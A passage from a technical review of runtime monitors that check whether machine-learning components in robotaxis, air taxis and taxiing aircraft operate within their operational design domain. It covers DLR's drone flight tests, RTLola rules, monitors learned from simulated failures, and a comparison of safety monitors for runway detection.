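The main benefit is that the vehicle remains available more of the time. Suppose dirt and faults shorten a robotaxi's sensor range during 3% of its driving hours. If every such problem ends the trip, the company loses all those hours. If a restricted domain covers four fifths of them, the company loses only 0.6% of its driving hours. The car also makes fewer emergency stops, which carry risks. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* cites 2024 work by Lee and colleagues in which the timing of the final manoeuvre and the way the car stopped affected how safe the outcome was.

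However, engineers have much more to verify. A car with eight sensors that can each be working, degraded or failed has 6,561 possible states of health, too many to test on the road. The designer can group them into perhaps four modes, which makes the supervisor's logic small enough to check exhaustively. But the grouping has to be right, and two minor faults together may be worse than one would expect from either alone.

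The thresholds are also hard to justify. A sample requirement in Czarnecki's slides is that a car should detect pedestrians within 10 m and miss no more than one in a billion. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion independent trials with no misses. Each restricted domain relies on a different set of sensors, so in principle each needs its own evidence. Basing a threshold on one small experiment can produce odd values, such as the rain limits in Yu and colleagues' table.

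Designers can reduce the number of thresholds by basing a boundary on a single ability. Brettin and colleagues do this for cars that call a remote operator at the edge of their own domain, for example at a construction site. If the connection fails there, the operator can't steer, and the car is in a place its software was not designed for. They propose a middle zone outside the car's own domain, where remote driving is allowed only if the car can stop safely without the connection. The car would need a system designed to do this, but stopping safely is easier than driving through the site, and testers can check that ability directly.

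Drivers may be confused about which mode the car is in. A Level 3 driver who sees the car slow to 80 km/h may not know whether a sensor has failed, the rain is too heavy or a handover is coming. Drivers may also learn to ignore early warnings, because if the forecast is accurate, a standard warning issued at a probability of 12% will be a false alarm nearly nine times out of ten. It is probably better for the car to adjust its speed in many small steps and show the driver only whether they have to take over. A Level 4 car has no driver to confuse, so restricted domains suit it better, provided its operator can show that each one is safe.

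## A formally specified monitor in flight: the German Aerospace Center's air-taxi experiment

Time windows, warning levels and separate thresholds for leaving and re-entering the domain make a monitor's rules longer, and programmers can easily get one wrong in ordinary code. A formal language reduces this risk because each rule has an exact mathematical meaning that software can analyse before the vehicle moves. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) used such a language for part of an ODD monitor and tested the monitor on a drone in October 2022.

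The drone stood in for an air taxi, a small aircraft meant to carry passengers across a city. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes how a neural network searches images from a downward-facing camera for people on the ground as the air taxi approaches a landing pad. If the network detects anyone, the air taxi has to break off the landing and could use another pad. A false detection therefore causes a delay, but failing to detect a person puts them in immediate danger.

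### What the European guidance asks

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set out what it expects of learned components like this one in a concept paper. The latest finished version, Issue 02, dates from 2024 and covers software that assists people or works alongside them. It is guidance issued ahead of future rules, so its objectives are not yet binding.

EASA distinguishes the operational domain of a whole system from the ODD of a learned component inside it. An aircraft can therefore be within its own limits while its person detector is outside its ODD. Issue 02 has four objectives for monitoring the component:

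- **EXP-05:** the system can check that the component's inputs are within the ODD, "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution".
- **EXP-06:** it can check that the outputs are within the expected performance limits.
- **EXP-07:** it can check that the component's confidence in its outputs is high enough.
- **EXP-08:** it records the results of these checks.

Because EXP-05 uses the word "distribution", a list of limits is not enough to satisfy it. Suppose a detector's training images were taken at heights between 20 and 50 m, but nine in ten were taken at about 40 m. A flight at 22 m is within the range, but the network was trained on few images from around that height.

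None of the four objectives sets a maximum rate of false alarms or missed exits. Under EXP-19, the system should inform its user of unsafe operating conditions early enough for the user to act, but the objective doesn't specify a time. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, writes that EASA gives developers only limited guidance on how to define the ODD.

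EASA is preparing binding rules. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency published its first proposal in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026. By September it had not yet responded to the comments or published a second proposal, which will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human may be far away or absent. This matters for pilotless air taxis because DLR's design relies on a pilot.

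### What each monitor checks

DLR's monitor has a sub-monitor for each of four conditions. The team chose the limits from the available training data and engineering judgment.

| Condition | Limits for the aircraft | Limits for the detector | Effect on the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m | Changes how large people appear |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s | Can cause motion blur |
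| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° | Changes the outline of a person |
| Position | The airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield | Changes the background |

Below 20 m the detector is outside its ODD, so nobody should rely on it to detect a person who walks onto the pad at the end of the landing. An air taxi descending at 2 m/s would spend its last ten seconds below that height.

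Position is a proxy here for the visual background. The team expected the background to be fairly uniform on the airfield, while the trees, streets and houses beyond it would make the detector less reliable. A geofence keeps the drone away from those surroundings, but it would not detect snow covering the concrete.

The position software also checks progress along the planned route by drawing a tube around it and starting a timer at each waypoint. In the flight that Torens and colleagues present, the drone stayed in the tube until the mission ended and it flew home. The timer showed that the drone reached one waypoint late and never came close enough to the last one.

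Daylight and good weather are limits for the whole aircraft, and no sub-monitor measures them directly. A separate out-of-distribution monitor detects some of their effects by calculating four properties of each picture, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

- **Brightness** is the average brightness of the pixels.
- **Saturation** is the average strength of the colours, which haze can reduce.
- **Entropy** measures how widely the brightness values are spread, and stands in for contrast.
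- **Edges** is the share of pixels where a filter finds a sharp change in brightness.

Fixed limits on these properties exclude very dark or blurred pictures. The monitor can also compare a picture with the training images, either one property at a time or with the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how the properties vary together. For a picture with properties $x$, it is

$$D = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T} \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)},$$

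where $\mu$ is the average of the training images and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix.

Suppose entropy and edges have a correlation of 0.8 in the training images. An image that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a distance of about 1.6. An image that is 1.5 above on entropy and 1.5 below on edges has a distance of about 4.7, because each value is ordinary on its own but the combination is rare. A cut-off at 3 would accept the first image and reject the second. A lower cut-off would reject more unsuitable images but leave the pilot without a usable detection more often.

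A safety switch marks the detector's output as trustworthy only if every condition holds and the picture resembles the training images. Otherwise, the design calls for a warning light and a count of the images that failed this check in the last 30 seconds. The pilot still sees the camera picture and decides whether to land.

The pilot would need to know how to interpret that count. If five checks each wrongly reject 1% of good images, independently of one another, the switch rejects about 5% of them. At the detector's top speed of 15 images a second, that is about 22 false alarms in every 30 seconds of normal flight, so a count of 22 would be harmless but one of, say, 200 would not.

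### The twelve flights

The team flew a six-rotor drone over two landing pads and a group of containers at Cochstedt, an airfield in Germany. They used mannequins in place of people. All twelve flights followed the same waypoints, but the team varied the height from 10 to 80 m and the speed from 5 to 15 m/s, and tilted the camera by 45 degrees in two flights. For the last flight, they stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens.

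The camera recorded 6,993 images. The team labelled a random sample of 587, which contained 684 objects for the detector to find. They then calculated the detector's precision, the share of its detections that were correct, and its recall, the share of the objects that it found.

| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Only those inside the ODD | 0.96 | 0.87 |

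The detector performs far better inside the ODD, which is good evidence that the ODD's limits are meaningful. Part of the difference may come from the scoring. A detection counts as correct only if its box and the hand-drawn box share at least half of their combined area. From 80 m a mannequin covers few pixels, so a box that is slightly off can count as both a miss and a false detection.

Even inside the ODD, the detector missed 13% of the objects. Torens and colleagues point out that an aircraft could hover for a few seconds and examine the scene many times. If the misses were independent, three looks would reduce the miss rate to about 0.2%. But consecutive pictures show the same person against the same background, so the detector may well miss that person again.

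The scores describe only the detector, and Torens and colleagues report no rates of false alarms or missed exits for the monitor. Most of the flights outside the ODD were so far outside that even a poor height or angle reading would have given the right verdict. Two flights were planned at 20 m, exactly the lower height limit, and the slower one, at 5 m/s, was also within the speed limit. If errors in the measured height were symmetrical, about half of that flight's readings at 20 m would fall on each side of the limit, so it would have been a good test of flicker.

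The flights also can't show whether 50 m is the right upper limit. The team flew at 40 m and 80 m, and the detector might start to fail anywhere in between.

The tape gave a clearer result. The edge value stayed at or below 0.01 with tape on the lens and at or above 0.1 without it, so any threshold between those values would have separated the two sets of pictures. The other three properties hardly changed. But the test covered only one strong, even blur on one flight. A smear over a corner of the lens could blur a person in that part of the picture while barely changing the average edge value.

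In these tests the monitor was not connected to the autopilot. The team also did not address whether the detector and its monitor should run on separate hardware, so a computer fault could have disabled both.

### From a model of the domain to RTLola

The rules for height, speed and camera angle ran in RTLola, a language in which the author writes a monitor as equations over streams of data. A stream is a series of values over time, such as successive height readings. In *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, Torens, Gupta and colleagues show how to generate the RTLola rules automatically from a model of the ODD:

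1. An expert enters the conditions and their limits in a graphical tool, for example a height of 20 to 50 m with warnings at 25 and 45 m.
2. The tool exports them as a structured text file.
3. A script turns each condition into an RTLola input and each limit into a trigger, a rule that raises an alarm.
4. Someone matches the names in the model with the names in the aircraft's data by hand.

The generated rules are simple comparisons, but RTLola can also refer to earlier values. Suppose the detector needs a height of 20 to 50 m and a sun at least 10 degrees above the horizon, and both must have held for the last two seconds. With one reading a second, the monitor is:

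```
input height: Float64
input sun: Float64
output now_ok := height >= 20.0 && height <= 50.0 && sun >= 10.0
output steady := now_ok
    && now_ok.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: false)
    && now_ok.offset(by: -2).defaults(to: false)
trigger !steady "outside the domain"
```

The `offset` terms fetch the values from one and two readings ago, and `defaults` supplies "false" when there is no earlier reading. Here is the result for an air taxi that descends at 1.2 m/s shortly after sunrise:

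| Time | Height | Sun | `now_ok` | `steady` | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 24.0 m | 9.998° | false | false | yes |
| 1 s | 22.8 m | 10.001° | true | false | yes |
| 2 s | 21.6 m | 10.003° | true | false | yes |
| 3 s | 20.4 m | 10.006° | true | true | no |
| 4 s | 19.2 m | 10.008° | false | false | yes |

The sun is high enough from the second reading on, but the alarm continues until three readings in a row pass the check. When the aircraft drops below 20 m, the alarm returns at once. The rule therefore requires a dwell time to re-enter the ODD but not to leave it.

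### What the analysis guarantees

Before a monitor runs, RTLola's software analyses its equations. It rejects any equation that depends on its own current value, because such an equation may have no solution or several. It also works out how many past values each equation needs. The example needs only the latest value of `now_ok` and the two before it, so its memory use stays constant however long it runs.

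Counting readings is risky if the sensor's rate can change. At ten readings a second, the same three values would cover only 0.2 seconds. The specification can instead use a two-second window, but then any number of readings might arrive within it. RTLola avoids storing them all by evaluating the window at a fixed rate and keeping summaries instead. If it evaluates the window twice a second, it needs to store only four half-second summaries.

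The amount of calculation for each new set of readings also has a limit, so engineers can check that a given processor will finish before the next set arrives. These limits are valuable on a small flight computer that does several jobs, where a monitor that slowly filled the memory could endanger the flight.

However, the analysis can't guarantee that the readings arrive. If the height sensor stops sending data, an equation that is evaluated only when a new value arrives produces no verdict, while one that reuses the last value keeps accepting an old height. The specification therefore needs a rule for missing data. Torens, Gupta and colleagues note that if a sensor fails, the monitor can't determine whether the ODD holds, and the aircraft can't safely use the learned component.

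### Correct rules and wrong readings

A formal language also makes a rule easier to review, and engineers can run the same rule on recorded flights and on board. Torens, Gupta and colleagues tested their generated rules on logs from the drone flights and from a simulated Boeing 737 whose autopilot they had commanded to leave its ODD. The monitor reported violations in the logs, but the researchers give no error counts.

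As with the PVS proofs for geofences, the guarantee is only that the monitor evaluates $\mathrm{Spec}(\hat{c})$ correctly. The measured conditions $\hat{c}$ may still be wrong. The sun angle in the example changes by 0.01 degrees in four seconds, far less than the likely error in calculating it, so the exact second at which the alarm ends means very little.

Converting the data can also introduce errors. The drone's log gives height in millimetres above sea level, while the ODD gives it in metres above the ground. The generated rule in the paper has limits of 200 and 230 m, which fits ground 180 m above sea level. If someone forgot to convert millimetres to metres, a drone at a permitted 30 m above the ground would give a reading of 210,000 and set off a constant alarm, which testers would notice immediately.

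A mix-up between two definitions of zero height would be harder to spot. Satellite receivers measure height from an idealised surface that lies more than 40 m below sea level in central Germany. DLR's flight monitor calculates height above ground by subtracting the terrain height on a map from the satellite height. If the map measured from sea level and nobody corrected for the difference, a drone 3 m above the ground could appear to be about 48 m above it. The monitor would accept that height, and RTLola's analysis would not detect the error.

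Like SAE's "fair weather", conditions such as "cloudy" or "urban" need measurable definitions before a monitor can check them. Torens, Gupta and colleagues suggest borrowing definitions from an existing ODD language, which defines light rain, for example, by limits on drop size and rain rate.

### A catalogue of known situations

A list of conditions can also leave out something that nobody thought of. Under the permissive convention that Shakeri describes, the monitor then accepts it. In 2025, Saxena, Grundt and colleagues, in *Towards Runtime Detection of Novel Traffic Situations*, proposed the opposite approach for cars. Experts write formal descriptions $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the traffic situations they already know, and the monitor reports anything that matches none of them. For a current situation $\sigma$ the rule is

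$$\sigma \text{ is known} \iff \sigma \text{ satisfies } S_1 \vee S_2 \vee \dots \vee S_m.$$

The immediate purpose is to save storage. A test car with cameras, radar and lidar can produce around 5 GB of data a second, and most of it shows ordinary driving. With the catalogue, the car records only unfamiliar situations. Experts then study the recordings and add new descriptions to the catalogue, so the car stops recording similar situations.

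Their example is a two-lane motorway. The catalogue starts empty, so every situation is new. The experts then add three descriptions: a car in the left lane, a car alone in the right lane, and a car with another vehicle at least 50 m behind it in the left lane. They can draw each description as a picture, which software converts into logic. Saxena and colleagues ran monitors for these descriptions in a driving simulator but report no error rates.

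The descriptions are much easier to check than a trained network. For example, the paper's formula for the car on the right lane uses the edges of the left lane, probably because of a misprint, and a reader can find that mistake in a minute. A monitor that used the printed formula would report a car alone on the right lane as new.

The monitor can only detect surprises in the attributes that the catalogue describes. The formula for the empty road requires that no other *car* is in range, so a motorway with a pedestrian on it would still match and count as known. The monitor also depends on perception. If dust hides a stopped lorry from the cameras, the situation looks like an empty road, which is one of the most familiar in the catalogue.

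False alarms are likely at first. A vehicle 45 m behind in the left lane is ordinary but matches none of the three descriptions. False alarms hardly matter for recording, where each one uses some storage, but they would make the small catalogue useless for deciding when to hand over to a driver. If experts considered only whether each of five places around the car was occupied, two lanes would already give 64 combinations. One description can cover many of them, but a broader description is more likely to include something dangerous that the experts did not have in mind.

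## Monitors learned from simulated failures

Experts have to write every description in Saxena and colleagues' catalogue, and DLR's team chose its limits partly by engineering judgment. Both approaches need somebody who knows which conditions matter, and the developers of a neural network often don't. For example, a network trained on thousands of labelled photographs to read speed signs might fail because of the car's speed or the weather, which the labels don't mention.

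*Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) describes how to find such conditions by simulating the whole vehicle many times, recording when it gets into danger, and training a monitor to recognise the conditions that come before. In 2022 the group, based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, developed this into a framework for learning ODD monitors. The framework defines the ODD as the conditions in which the learned component does not endanger the vehicle, so nobody has to list them in advance.

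Cluitmans (2025), in the bachelor's thesis *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, restates the framework's definition. Let $\tau$ be everything that has happened in a run so far, $\mathrm{obs}(\tau)$ the part of it that the monitor can observe, and $\varphi$ the set of safe runs. With a prediction horizon of $d$ steps, an observation $\sigma$ is inside the domain if

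$$\tau\tau' \in \varphi \quad \text{for every } \tau \text{ with } \mathrm{obs}(\tau)=\sigma \text{ and every } \tau' \text{ of length } d,$$

where $\tau'$ is a possible continuation of the run. The definition is strict. If one continuation in a thousand ends in a crash, the observation is outside the domain and a perfect monitor would raise an alarm. Cluitmans points out that people might accept such a small risk to avoid constant interruptions.

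### From simulated runs to a monitor

Torfah and colleagues tried the method on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a runway while it taxis. A neural network estimates from a camera on the wing how far the aircraft is from the line, and a controller steers accordingly. The full method has six steps:

1. **Describe the surroundings.** A short program gives the range and probability of each condition. For TaxiNet, the time was between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., it rained in a third of the runs, and the aircraft started up to 8 m from the centreline.
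2. **Simulate.** Software draws conditions at random, runs the system in a simulator and checks a safety property. The aircraft had to get within 2.5 m of the line in ten seconds and stay there.
3. **Cut and label.** Software cuts each run into short windows, removes anything the real vehicle couldn't observe, and labels each window by whether the property fails soon afterwards.
4. **Fit a monitor.** A learning algorithm looks for a simple rule that predicts the labels, such as a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions.
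5. **Test it in new runs.** Each missed exit or false alarm is a counterexample.
6. **Add the counterexamples to the data and fit the monitor again.** The loop ends when the monitor is good enough or stops improving.

Steps 5 and 6 are called counterexample-guided refinement. The TaxiNet study used 500 simulations and presented this refinement as a possible extension. Even with coarse categories for time, cloud, rain, starting position and skid marks, there were 6,144 combinations of conditions, so most can't have appeared in the data and the tree has to generalise from those that did.

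The labels in step 3 determine the warning time. For TaxiNet, the software skipped five time steps after each window and then checked the next ten. It labelled the window as safe if the property held in at least eight of them, so a brief violation didn't count as a failure. Torfah and colleagues advise choosing a horizon long enough for the vehicle's fallback to work.

### A tree for ten runs

Suppose ten taxiing runs end as follows, and the learning algorithm may ask only about the sky and the time of day.

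| Conditions | Runs | Runs that failed | Tree's verdict | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy morning | 1 | 0 | Inside | None |
| Cloudy afternoon | 2 | 0 | Inside | None |
| Clear morning | 3 | 1 | Inside | 1 missed exit |
| Clear afternoon | 4 | 3 | Outside | 1 false alarm |

The algorithm first chooses which variable to split the runs by. A common measure for this is the Gini impurity, $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of failures in a group. It is zero if all the runs in the group ended the same way. For all ten runs together it is 0.48. Splitting them by sky lowers the average to 0.34, because no cloudy run failed, while splitting by time lowers it only to 0.45. The tree therefore splits by sky first, then by time if the sky is clear.

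The tree misses one of the four failures (25%) and raises a false alarm in one of the six safe runs (17%). If the designer considers a missed failure five times as bad as a false alarm, the tree should also raise an alarm on clear mornings, which would catch the missed failure but add two false alarms.

Torfah and colleagues weighted the errors similarly for TaxiNet, and the resulting monitors raised more false alarms but missed fewer dangerous situations. They argue against aiming for a monitor that never misses, because it would usually raise so many alarms that people would ignore it.

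### Only what the vehicle can observe

A simulator contains the exact position of every object and shadow, which a real aircraft doesn't have. A monitor trained on those values would do well in simulation but be useless in flight, so step 3 removes them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise notes that engineers can't directly monitor every property they have verified.

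Torfah and colleagues also recommend leaving out some of the available data. They suggest that TaxiNet's monitor use the weather and the time, but not the camera images or the network's own output. This protects the monitor against a common-cause failure, but the camera may be the only sensor on board that can detect the conditions that make the network fail.

In the first TaxiNet experiment, the tree used only the weather, the time and the aircraft's starting position. It raised alarms mainly between noon and 6 p.m. in clear weather. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow confused the network at those times. On very cloudy afternoons, when there was no shadow, the tree raised far fewer alarms.

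Clear afternoons are therefore a proxy for the shadow, and one learned on one runway may not work on another. If an aircraft taxis in the opposite direction, its shadow falls on the other side, and the network might have trouble in the morning instead.

Broken cloud is a problem even on the original runway. Suppose the shadow appears on 30% of partly cloudy afternoons and always causes a failure. A monitor that can observe only the cloud type and the time gets the same readings whether or not the shadow is there. If it always raises an alarm on partly cloudy afternoons, 70% of those alarms will be false, and if it never does, it will miss every failure. More simulations can't help, because the readings don't distinguish afternoons with the shadow from those without it.

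Torfah and colleagues allow the monitor to estimate hidden quantities from observable ones. Software could therefore calculate the direction of the shadow from the date, time, position and heading, and a light sensor could check whether the sun is shining.

The first monitor missed a second cause of failure, the black skid marks that covered the centreline near the 1,000-foot markers. In many runs the aircraft still left the runway there. The team added skid marks to the monitor's inputs and extended its window to ten steps. The new monitor switched to manual control after ten steps on the marks and back to TaxiNet once the aircraft had passed them. A real aircraft would need a way to locate the marks, such as a survey of the runway.

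Torfah and colleagues illustrate both monitors with example runs but don't give error rates. The experiment shows that the method can find causes nobody had listed, but that a person may still have to work out which input is missing.

### Conformance testing

Conformance testing compares a monitor's verdicts with the correct answers in new runs. If the runs are independent, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the number needed. To be within $\varepsilon$ of the true error rate, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, a tester needs

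$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

runs. For an error of at most 2 percentage points and 95% confidence, that is about 4,600. The tester has to count whole runs, because successive windows from one run are nearly identical.

The guarantee covers only runs drawn in the same way as the test runs, and only the average error, which can be misleading if failures are rare. If 1% of runs fail, a monitor that never raises an alarm has an error rate of 1%. To measure the share of missed exits to within 2 percentage points, the tester needs about 4,600 failing runs, or roughly 460,000 runs in all at that failure rate.

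Repeated testing weakens the guarantee too. A loop that tests 50 candidate monitors and accepts the first one to pass has 50 chances to accept a bad one by luck. To keep 95% confidence over all 50 tests, each test needs about 9,500 new runs. Testers can't reuse the counterexamples as new runs, because the loop selected them from cases that an earlier monitor got wrong.

### Decision trees in three driving scenarios

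Cluitmans used a variation of the 2022 framework to predict whether a simulated car would hit a parked one. The monitor's inputs were the distances from the car's two front corners to the parked car, how fast each distance was changing, and the steering angle. It used five time steps of data to predict the situation ten steps, or one second, later. If it raised an alarm, the car braked. Each scenario went through 50 rounds of learning, with 2,000 new runs per round.

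In the first scenario, the cars collided if and only if they were in the same lane, and the monitor had an extra input showing whether they were. In the second, the car drove along a road with the parked car in view. In the third, it pulled out from behind the parked car.

| Scenario | Runs with a collision, no monitor | Runs with a collision, final monitor | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
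| Same lane or not | 27.40% | 0.00% | 27.40% |
| Driving along a road | 38.40% | 2.50% | 40.15% |
| Pulling out | 35.48% | 5.40% | 74.13% |

The first result mainly confirms that the software works, because the outcome depends on a single condition. The second is more impressive because the monitor prevented more than nine in ten collisions with few unnecessary alarms. In the third scenario, the monitor raised alarms about twice as often as the car had collided without it. If the runs were otherwise comparable, the car braked unnecessarily in at least three in five of the runs that would have ended safely.

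These figures may be somewhat too favorable, because Cluitmans measured them on the runs that supplied the first monitor's training data. More learning didn't always improve the monitors. In the third scenario, the alarm rate came close to 100% in some later rounds, and Cluitmans considers the early monitors better overall.

One likely reason is that each question in the tree concerns a single input. Whether a car can stop depends on both its distance and its speed, so the tree has to approximate one sloping boundary with many small steps. The final tree for the third scenario had 415 nodes. A person can check a tree with three questions in a minute, but a tree with hundreds of nodes loses much of that readability. Giving the monitor the time to collision as an input might work better than adding more questions.

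Every remaining collision followed a late alarm, so the brakes prevented the collision whenever the alarm came at least a second ahead. Whether one second is enough depends on the car's speed. A car that would hit an obstacle in one second at its current speed $v$ can stop in time only if $v^2/(2a) \le v$, where $a$ is its deceleration, which means $v \le 2a$. If the brakes act instantly and slow the car at 6 m/s², the limit is 43 km/h. A faster car would need a longer horizon, and its monitor would probably raise more false alarms.

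Cluitmans could not count false alarms directly, because once an alarm makes the car brake, nobody can tell whether it would have crashed. Replaying the run without the monitor did not help, because the alarm changed the sequence of random numbers that controlled the rest of the run. A tester could instead record the alarms without letting the car react to them.

### Learning a model first

In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) argue that monitors trained only on observable data need many samples and are often inaccurate. Their method first learns a model of how the system moves between states, including states that the monitor can't observe. During operation, the monitor uses its observations to infer which states are likely and how risky they are.

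The model gives each probability as a range. Suppose a rare state came up three times in training and never led to a failure. A simple count would put the risk at zero, whereas the model might give a range from zero to 50%. The monitor uses the values that make the overall risk highest, so its estimates are cautious where there is little data. Conformance testing then identifies the observations for which the risk is still very uncertain, and the software runs more simulations around them. Learning stops when the ranges are narrow enough on average.

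In a simulation of one robot avoiding another, monitors based on simple counts underestimated the risk in almost half the test runs. Monitors based on ranges almost always overestimated it, which is the safer error. The range-based monitors were also more accurate than a regression model and a neural method that learned directly from observations.

With unlimited data, the estimates converge to the best that any monitor could achieve with the same observations, but only if the model includes all the relevant state variables. When Skurka and colleagues withheld some of these variables in a test based on snakes and ladders, the monitor sometimes underestimated the risk. In a simulated airport with 10,760 states, every method they tried gave estimates far from the ideal.

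*Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) combines learning a monitor with mathematically checking the finished monitor against a model of the system. In *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a monitor to choose among several learned controllers based on the conditions, so a trip doesn't have to end when the system leaves one controller's domain.

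### When the simulator is wrong

All of these monitors learn from simulated failures, and a simulator can be wrong in at least two ways. First, it can misrepresent how often conditions such as wet weather occur. If a monitor errs in 1% of dry runs and 10% of wet ones, its error rate is 4% when a third of the runs are wet and 6.4% when 60% are. Testers can correct for this if they know the local weather.

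Conditions that are missing from the simulation or badly simulated are harder to deal with. TaxiNet's scenarios had no snow and no night. A tree still classifies conditions absent from its training data, so one with the rule "clear and after noon" would treat a clear night at 10 p.m. as a sunny afternoon. If the simulator draws wet concrete without reflections, the network may do well in simulated rain but fail in real rain, and the monitor will wrongly classify real rain as safe.

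Torfah and colleagues suggest more simulations, more varied inputs and a deliberate search for conditions in which the monitor fails. The added simulations and the search still take place inside the simulator. For surroundings that nobody can model in advance, they propose deriving an assumption about the environment that the vehicle can check with its own sensors, but say this work is at a very early stage. A simpler precaution is to set fixed limits so that the learned monitor operates only at the hours and in the weather it was trained on. A detector for unfamiliar images could cover some of what those limits miss.

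### When the component changes

A learned domain applies only to the version of the component it was learned from. In earlier work, some of the same researchers retrained TaxiNet with images of clear afternoons, and the shadow stopped causing trouble. The old monitor would have raised false alarms about the improved network every sunny afternoon. It would be more dangerous if retraining made the network worse in morning haze, because the old monitor would miss those exits from the domain.

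Because the method is largely automatic, developers can run it again after every update. Salvi, Weiß and Trapp (2024), in *Online Identification of Operational Design Domains of Automated Driving System Features*, propose also updating the domain after the vehicle is in service. In a case study of a lane-change assistant, they report a "55% improvement in scalability", which let the system operate in a broader domain. But if the domain changes, somebody has to tell the driver and perhaps the authority that approved the original domain.

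*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* offers a partial remedy with a method for deriving a domain from recorded conditions. Each recorded condition $x_i$ that counts as inside gives a new condition $x$ a score $\alpha_i(x)$ between 0 and 1, depending on how close the two are. The scores combine as

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr),$$

so scores of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.8, and $x$ is inside if the total reaches a threshold. The same data always produce the same domain, in whatever order they arrive. An authority could therefore reproduce the boundary, although it would still have to approve a new one whenever the data changed.

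### What a learned domain promises

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes the operational design domain (ODD) as the boundaries within which the system is required to work properly. The manufacturer therefore promises that the system will work within its written ODD, and breaks that promise if, for example, a car approved for rain crashes in rain.

Defining the domain by observed failures doesn't commit the developer to making the system work in any particular conditions. If the network fails in rain, the learning algorithm removes rain from the domain, and the system still works everywhere inside it. A worse network therefore gets a smaller domain. A buyer also can't learn much from a tree with 415 nodes about whether the car will work in the conditions on their commute.

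Torfah and colleagues don't answer this objection directly in their tutorial. They accept that learned monitors lack the hard guarantees of many formally specified ones, and they want people to be able to inspect the learned monitors. Inspection helps an engineer look for mistakes, but it doesn't commit the manufacturer to anything.

One possible solution is to separate a system's capability, which its developer determines, from its ODD, which a third party controls. Mut, a researcher at the German Aerospace Center, makes this distinction in a set of slides. In one example, the system can handle braking forces up to 3 kN but the ODD allows only 2 kN.

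The learned domain could serve as the capability. The manufacturer would publish a written ODD and would have to show in simulation that the learned domain covers all of it. If retraining removed clear afternoons from the learned domain but not from the written ODD, the monitor should still raise the alarm on clear afternoons, but the manufacturer would have to treat the gap as a defect and repair it.

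## How reliable monitors are: detectors compared on vision-based landing

A manufacturer that publishes an ODD needs to know how often its monitor will fail to detect that the system has left the ODD, but few of the projects described so far measured this. Dario and colleagues' landing study is unusual because it tests an ODD monitor, an out-of-distribution monitor and an out-of-model-scope monitor on the same network and images.

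### One network, three monitors

The network, YOLOv5-n, is a small object detector that draws a box around the runway in images from LARD, a public dataset of landing approaches. The team trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. A box counted as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of their combined area. By that strict standard, the network was wrong on about 447 of the test images (20.2%).

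The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the approach cone. The out-of-distribution monitor calculates the same four image properties as the air-taxi monitor and rejects an image if any of them is more extreme than in almost all the training images.

For each runway that the network detects, the out-of-model-scope monitor reads the numbers in one of the network's last layers. Beforehand, the team collected these numbers for correct detections, sorted the detections into groups and recorded the range of each number within each group. The monitor rejects a new detection unless all its numbers fall within the ranges of at least one group. For example, if a group's ranges are 2 to 5 and 0 to 1, a detection with the values 3 and 0.4 fits that group, but one with 3 and 1.6 does not.

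The study scores all three with measures from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. When each image is simply right or wrong, they are:

- **Safety gain:** the share of all images on which the network is wrong and the monitor rejects the image.
- **Residual hazard:** the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the image.
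- **Availability cost:** the share on which the network is right and the monitor rejects the image.

The first two measures always add up to the network's error rate, here 20.2%. All three are based on the network's errors, not on the limits of the ODD. If the ODD monitor correctly reports that the aircraft is outside the cone, the rejection still counts against the monitor whenever the network finds the runway.

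### What each monitor caught

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Rejected images on which the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

The monitors mostly caught different errors. Dario and colleagues also tested them in pairs, and the safety gain from all three minus the gain from a pair shows what the third monitor added. Only the ODD monitor caught about 58 of the 447 errors, which were in images that looked ordinary but came from outside the cone. Only the out-of-distribution monitor caught about 51, in images with unusual brightness, colour or detail. Only the out-of-model-scope monitor caught another 51, in images that passed the position and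 picture checks but produced unusual values inside the network. More than one monitor caught about 55, and all three missed about 232.

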